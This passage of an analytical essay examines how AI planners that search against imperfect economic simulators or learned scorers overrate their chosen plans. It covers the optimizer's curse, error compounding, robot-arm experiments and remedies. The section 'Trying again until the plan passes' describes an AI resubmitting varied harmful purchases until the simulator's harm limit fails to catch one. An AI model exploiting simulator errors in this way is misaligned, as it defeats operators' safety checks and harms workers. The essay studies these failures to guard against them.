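|---|---|---|---|
| Raise GDP through taxes | +8.89% | +13.29% | (the goal) |
| The same, with an epidemic in 2020 | +10.29% | +15.28% | (the goal) |
| Raise GDP through pension rules | +2.05% | +3.10% | (the goal) |
| Raise welfare through taxes | +34.40% | −12.39% | −11.11% |
| Build up the pension fund | +87.11% | −3.41% | −2.47% |

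The lower GDP under the welfare goal is a side effect, but not necessarily harmful. The welfare measure counts work as a negative, so people can be better off working less and producing less. The pension result is more worrying, because the language model built up the fund by raising the average contribution rate from 9.4% to 17.5%. A limit on lost GDP or on contributions could have ruled out such policies during the search.

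The size of the 34.40% welfare gain has no clear meaning, because adding the same constant to everybody's utility would change the percentage without changing any decision in the simulation.

Mi and colleagues measured all these gains in the Economic World Model, the same simulator the language model used to choose its policies. The experiment shows that a language model can propose policies and use simulated results to do better on the goal it was given. That ability is useful. In an earlier EconGym experiment, the economy lasted only seven simulated years when language models controlled taxes, pensions and the central bank. It lasted 78 when a language model ran only the central bank, a standard formula set taxes, and an agent that learned by trial and error managed pensions. This result also suggests that a language model without a simulator is easy to beat.

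The planning experiment scored the chosen taxes in the same simulator used to select them, so their measured benefit includes the simulator's error. The experiment therefore does not show that the taxes would help the real United States.

The result is open to doubt because it depends on how much more people work when they keep more of their pay, and the household network's least accurate predictions are of changes in hours. With *α* at a typical value of one-third, 13.29% more hours would raise output by 1.1329<sup>2/3</sup> − 1 = 8.7%, almost the entire gain. In survey data, hours and income rise together partly because working longer raises income, so a network that imitates the survey can wrongly predict that higher take-home pay makes people work longer. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that matching the survey does not identify causal effects.

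One way to test this would be to remove the data from around the 2018 US tax cut, retrain the households, predict how working hours would respond to the cut, and compare the prediction with independent estimates.

EconGym also shows why checking each policy separately may not be enough. Standard rules for taxes and interest rates worked better together than either did alone, but adding a standard pension rule gave the weakest overall results of the six combinations tried. Three AI systems could each approve their own policy after testing it with the other two held fixed, and the three policies could still damage the economy together.

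### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose an AI simulates 100 plans and picks the one with the highest simulated benefit. The plans' true benefits and the simulator's errors are independent of each other, and both average zero with a standard deviation of 1%.

The simulated benefits then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41%. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan's simulated benefit averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5%. True benefit and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of that, about 1.8%, is true benefit.

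The simulator's errors cancel out over all 100 plans, but its estimate for the chosen plan is biased upward because a plan is more likely to be chosen if the simulator overrates it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The overestimate is smaller when one option is much better than the rest, because that option would usually be chosen even if it weren't overrated.

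Comparing more plans increases the disappointment, but in this example it also finds better plans. The last column of the next table shows what happens when one plan in 1,000 exploits a mistake in the simulator, so that it appears to gain 10% but actually loses 20%.

| Plans compared | Winner looks worth | Winner delivers | Winner delivers on average, with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
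| 100 | 3.5% | 1.8% | −0.3% |
| 10,000 | 5.4% | 2.7% | −20% |

With the flaw, a lazy search is fairly safe and a thorough one is a disaster.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) works out the worst case. If the errors across *N* plans have a standard deviation of *σ*, the simulator can overrate the winning plan's advantage over the average plan by as much as *σ*√(*N* − 1). For 100 plans and a *σ* of 1 percentage point, that is almost 10 percentage points. This happens when nearly all of the error falls on the winning plan.

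A language model does not propose plans at random. If it sticks to taxes like those governments already use, it is less likely to propose by accident a strange plan that exploits a flaw in the simulator. But a more capable model might work out where the simulator is wrong.

### Trying again until the plan passes

The same selection undermines a limit on harm. Suppose a tin purchase would actually eliminate 4% of solder-shop jobs, the limit is 2%, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The purchase passes only if the simulator underestimates the loss by at least two standard deviations, which has a 2.3% chance.

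The AI then changes the dealers, the dates and the sizes of the lots, and submits the purchase again. If it tries 100 equally harmful versions and the simulator's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.977<sup>100</sup>, or 90%. To bring that chance back to 2.3%, the operator would have to lower the limit from 2% to about 0.5%. In practice, the simulator's errors would be similar across versions of the same purchase, so the chance would be lower than 90%, but it would still grow with every attempt.

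An AI that revises its plan until the simulator shows no harm need not be trying to deceive anyone. The operator wants it to revise plans that fail, and some revisions will really reduce the harm. But the AI will also stop revising if the harm remains and the simulator fails to show it.

Even without repeated attempts, a plan that passes can still be likely to cause harm if most candidates are harmful. Suppose the candidates' true job losses average 4%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the simulator's errors have the same standard deviation. About 8% of the candidates pass the 2% limit. Their simulated losses average 1.4%, but their true losses average 2.7%, and about four in five of them exceed the limit in reality. An AI could easily generate such a set of candidates if its profit rises with the amount of tin it buys.

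Search also steers an AI towards harms the simulator leaves out. The Austrian model has no foreign households, so among equally profitable purchases, those that mainly hurt people abroad would look the least harmful. An AI that used the model to find profitable purchases with little harm would therefore tend to choose them, even though nobody had told it to treat foreigners differently.

### Errors grow with the length of the plan

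A result called the simulation lemma limits how wrong a simulated total can be. Suppose each month of a plan is worth between 0 and 1, and the simulator values each month's outcome correctly but may get the chances of different outcomes wrong. Let *δ* be the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong outcomes in any one month. After *t* months, the simulated and real probabilities still agree on at least (1 − *δ*)<sup>*t*</sup> of the total. The remaining probability can make that month's value wrong by at most 1. Adding this up over *H* months gives

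error ≤ *H* − [1 − (1 − *δ*)<sup>*H*</sup>]/*δ*

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived this version. The older one, *δH*(*H* − 1)/2, is nearly the same for short plans and far too pessimistic for long ones. For a *δ* of 1%, the newer bound gives:

| Length of plan | Largest possible error | Share of the highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.64 | 5% |
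| 2 years | 2.57 | 11% |
| 10 years | 49.9 | 42% |

Doubling the plan from one year to two quadruples the largest possible error. Lobel and Parr use an example to prove that the general bound is tight, and it also applies to solder shops. Suppose the real industry has a 1% chance each month of closing for good, while the simulated industry never closes. Over two years, the simulator overstates the industry's expected working life by 2.57 months, although its forecast for any single month is almost perfect.

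If the simulator's rating of each plan is off by at most a certain amount, an AI that picks the plan with the highest rating can do worse than the best plan by up to twice that amount. This is because the simulator may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one, each by the full amount.

These figures describe the worst case. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a version in which the error grows only in proportion to the horizon, and argues that bad results in practice probably come less from errors accumulating than from the wrong kind of error at each step. For an economy, the bigger problem is that nobody knows *δ*. A simulator that tries to predict every firm's exact stocks will almost always be wrong about some of them, so *δ* would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. The lemma is a good reason to distrust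 long simulations, but it can't give a margin of safety for a real tax.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if an AI can vary its behaviour smoothly, a simulator either ranks every policy exactly as it would rank in reality or puts at least one pair in the wrong order. The result excludes cases where all policies are equally good, and it still holds if the AI considers only policies close to the best. The proof doesn't show that the misranked policies differ by much, or that a search would find them.

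The paper also gives a safe horizon, within which the simulator's estimate of the value of either of two policies is never off by more than *ε*. A simple rule is to look no further ahead than √(*ε*/*δ*). With a *δ* of 1% per month and a tolerance of one month's highest possible value, the rule gives √(1/0.01) = 10 months, and the paper's exact formula gives 11. To look two years ahead with the same tolerance, the operator would need a simulator with a *δ* of about 0.19% per month.

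### What happens when robots search

Researchers can measure the effect of search much more easily with robots and games, because they can carry out the chosen plan and see what happens. Bakshi and Bose gave a simulated robot arm the task of opening a drawer. The arm started from a policy copied from demonstrations. At each step, a planner generated 256 variations on what that policy would do and favoured those that a scorer rated highly. The scorer was a neural network trained on comparisons of pairs of short clips. The planner predicted the arm's movements perfectly, so only the scorer could be wrong.

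One scorer, trained on 300 comparisons made by one of the researchers, was 97% accurate on comparisons it had not seen, the best of any they trained. When the planner followed this scorer's ratings closely, it never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the copied policy, which did no search, opened it every time. With a perfect scorer, the same search did better than the copied policy, so searching was harmful only in combination with the scorer's errors.

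Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem because they used ordinary clips. Another scorer judged 88% of unseen pairs correctly, yet its ratings of the planner's own candidates correlated at only 0.07 with their true value. A simulator's record of good GDP forecasts could be just as poor a guide to how well it evaluates the unusual plans an AI comes up with.

Search is not always harmful. In another of Bakshi and Bose's tasks, opening a window, search helped no matter how many comparisons the scorer had learned from. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual results on a balancing task, probably because its planner planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated how well its plans would work, but by nearly the same amount, and there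 was no evidence that the new planner exploited the model's errors more than the simpler ones did.

Short plans and frequent corrections are a common precaution. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that some researchers simulate fewer than ten steps at a time for this reason. But looking only a short way ahead can make a planner less successful. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that never checked the real outcome succeeded in 23% of attempts when it looked five steps ahead and 36% when it looked thirty steps ahead. Checking after every step raised the five-step figure only to 30%. Governments would benefit less from this precaution because they may wait years to see the effects of a new retirement age.

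The errors may also occur where they do the most damage. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) examined models that predict Atari games and found that their errors in predicting the score were concentrated at moments when the player gained points or the game ended. An economic simulator might likewise predict ordinary months well but miss the month when a trader defaults.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to discount each plan's simulated benefit according to how uncertain it is. In the example with 100 plans, halving every score corrects the overestimate of the winner's benefit but doesn't change which plan wins, because all the scores shrink by the same proportion. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly argues that, in experiments, the best correction depends on whether the aim is to choose the best option or to estimate the value of the chosen one.

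Discounting does change the choice when the simulator is more reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose true benefits again average zero with a standard deviation of 1%. Plan A resembles past policies and has a simulated benefit of 3%, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5%. Plan B is new and has a simulated benefit of 4%, with an error whose standard deviation is 2%. The best estimate of each plan's true benefit is its simulated benefit divided by (1 + error variance), which gives 2.4% for A and 0.8% for B, so A is the better choice. To calculate this, the operator has to know how large the errors are, and has little evidence about that for a new kind of plan.

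An operator can also average several simulators. With 100 plans, the results would be:

| Simulators | Winner looks worth | Winner delivers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Four, with independent errors | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Four, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 3.2% | 2.0% |

Economic simulators rarely have independent errors. The British and Hungarian supply-chain models share a survey of which inputs each industry needs, so a mistake in the survey would affect both. Bakshi and Bose found that the disagreement among five scorers trained on the same comparisons understated their error by a factor of up to 2.8. Disagreement among five copies of the household network trained on one survey would probably understate their error too. A better set would include models whose predictions differ for a reason, such as the Economic World Model and Gertler's model.

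Pessimistic scoring uses the disagreement directly, by judging each plan by its worst result or by its average minus a penalty for disagreement. Early borrowing would score −0.489% instead of +0.098%, so the AI would not choose it as a way to raise GDP. Bakshi and Bose tried a penalty of this kind on the drawer task. These are the average scores, where higher is better:

| Method | Scorer trained on 500 computer-generated comparisons | Scorer trained on 300 human comparisons |
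|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 898 | 898 |
| Hard search | 504 | 216 |
| Hard search with a penalty for disagreement | 801 | 261 |
| Search limited by a test on the planner's own candidates | 840 | 852 |
| Hard search with a perfect scorer | 1,090 | 1,090 |

The penalty worked well with the computer-generated comparisons but hardly at all with the human ones, probably because the scorers trained on the human comparisons made the same mistakes, so their scores did not differ. Worst-case training of tax policies had a similar limit, as it guarded against unexpected workers but not errors in the simulated world. Pessimism can also make an AI reject every new idea, since simulators' predictions differ most for plans unlike anything in their data. The operator should therefore apply the same penalty to doing nothing, which can also be risky.

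Another option is to keep one simulator out of the search and use it only to score the winner. In the example, if the held-out simulator's errors were independent of the first simulator's, its estimate for the winner would on average be 1.8%, the true value. If the two simulators' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average estimate would be about 2.7%, still closer to the true value than the first simulator's 3.5%. Mi and colleagues did something similar by testing their chosen parameters on new random runs, but only a different model could expose an error in how the simulator represents borrowing or working hours.

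A held-out simulator also becomes less reliable as a check with repeated use. If the AI learns that its plan failed there and tries others until one passes, the simulator has become part of the search and is no longer an independent test. The operator would have to count and limit the attempts, and occasionally replace the simulator. Few countries have even one detailed model of their economy, so replacements may be hard to find.

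Bakshi and Bose got their most reliable results by testing the scorer against the true outcomes of 100 pairs of plans that the planner itself had proposed. They then let the planner search only as hard as the scorer's accuracy justified, which with the human comparisons meant not searching at all. With the other scorer, collecting new comparisons from the planner's own attempts helped even more. Together with the penalty for disagreement, these comparisons raised the average score to 975, which beat the copied policy.

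Nobody has a list of true outcomes to compare with for taxes or large purchases of tin. Economists could instead rank pairs of the plans the AI rates highest, but they may overlook the same things the simulator does. The planner relied too heavily on the drawer scorer when the researcher whose comparisons had trained it also did the test, and it opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher did the test, the planner barely searched and opened the drawer every time.
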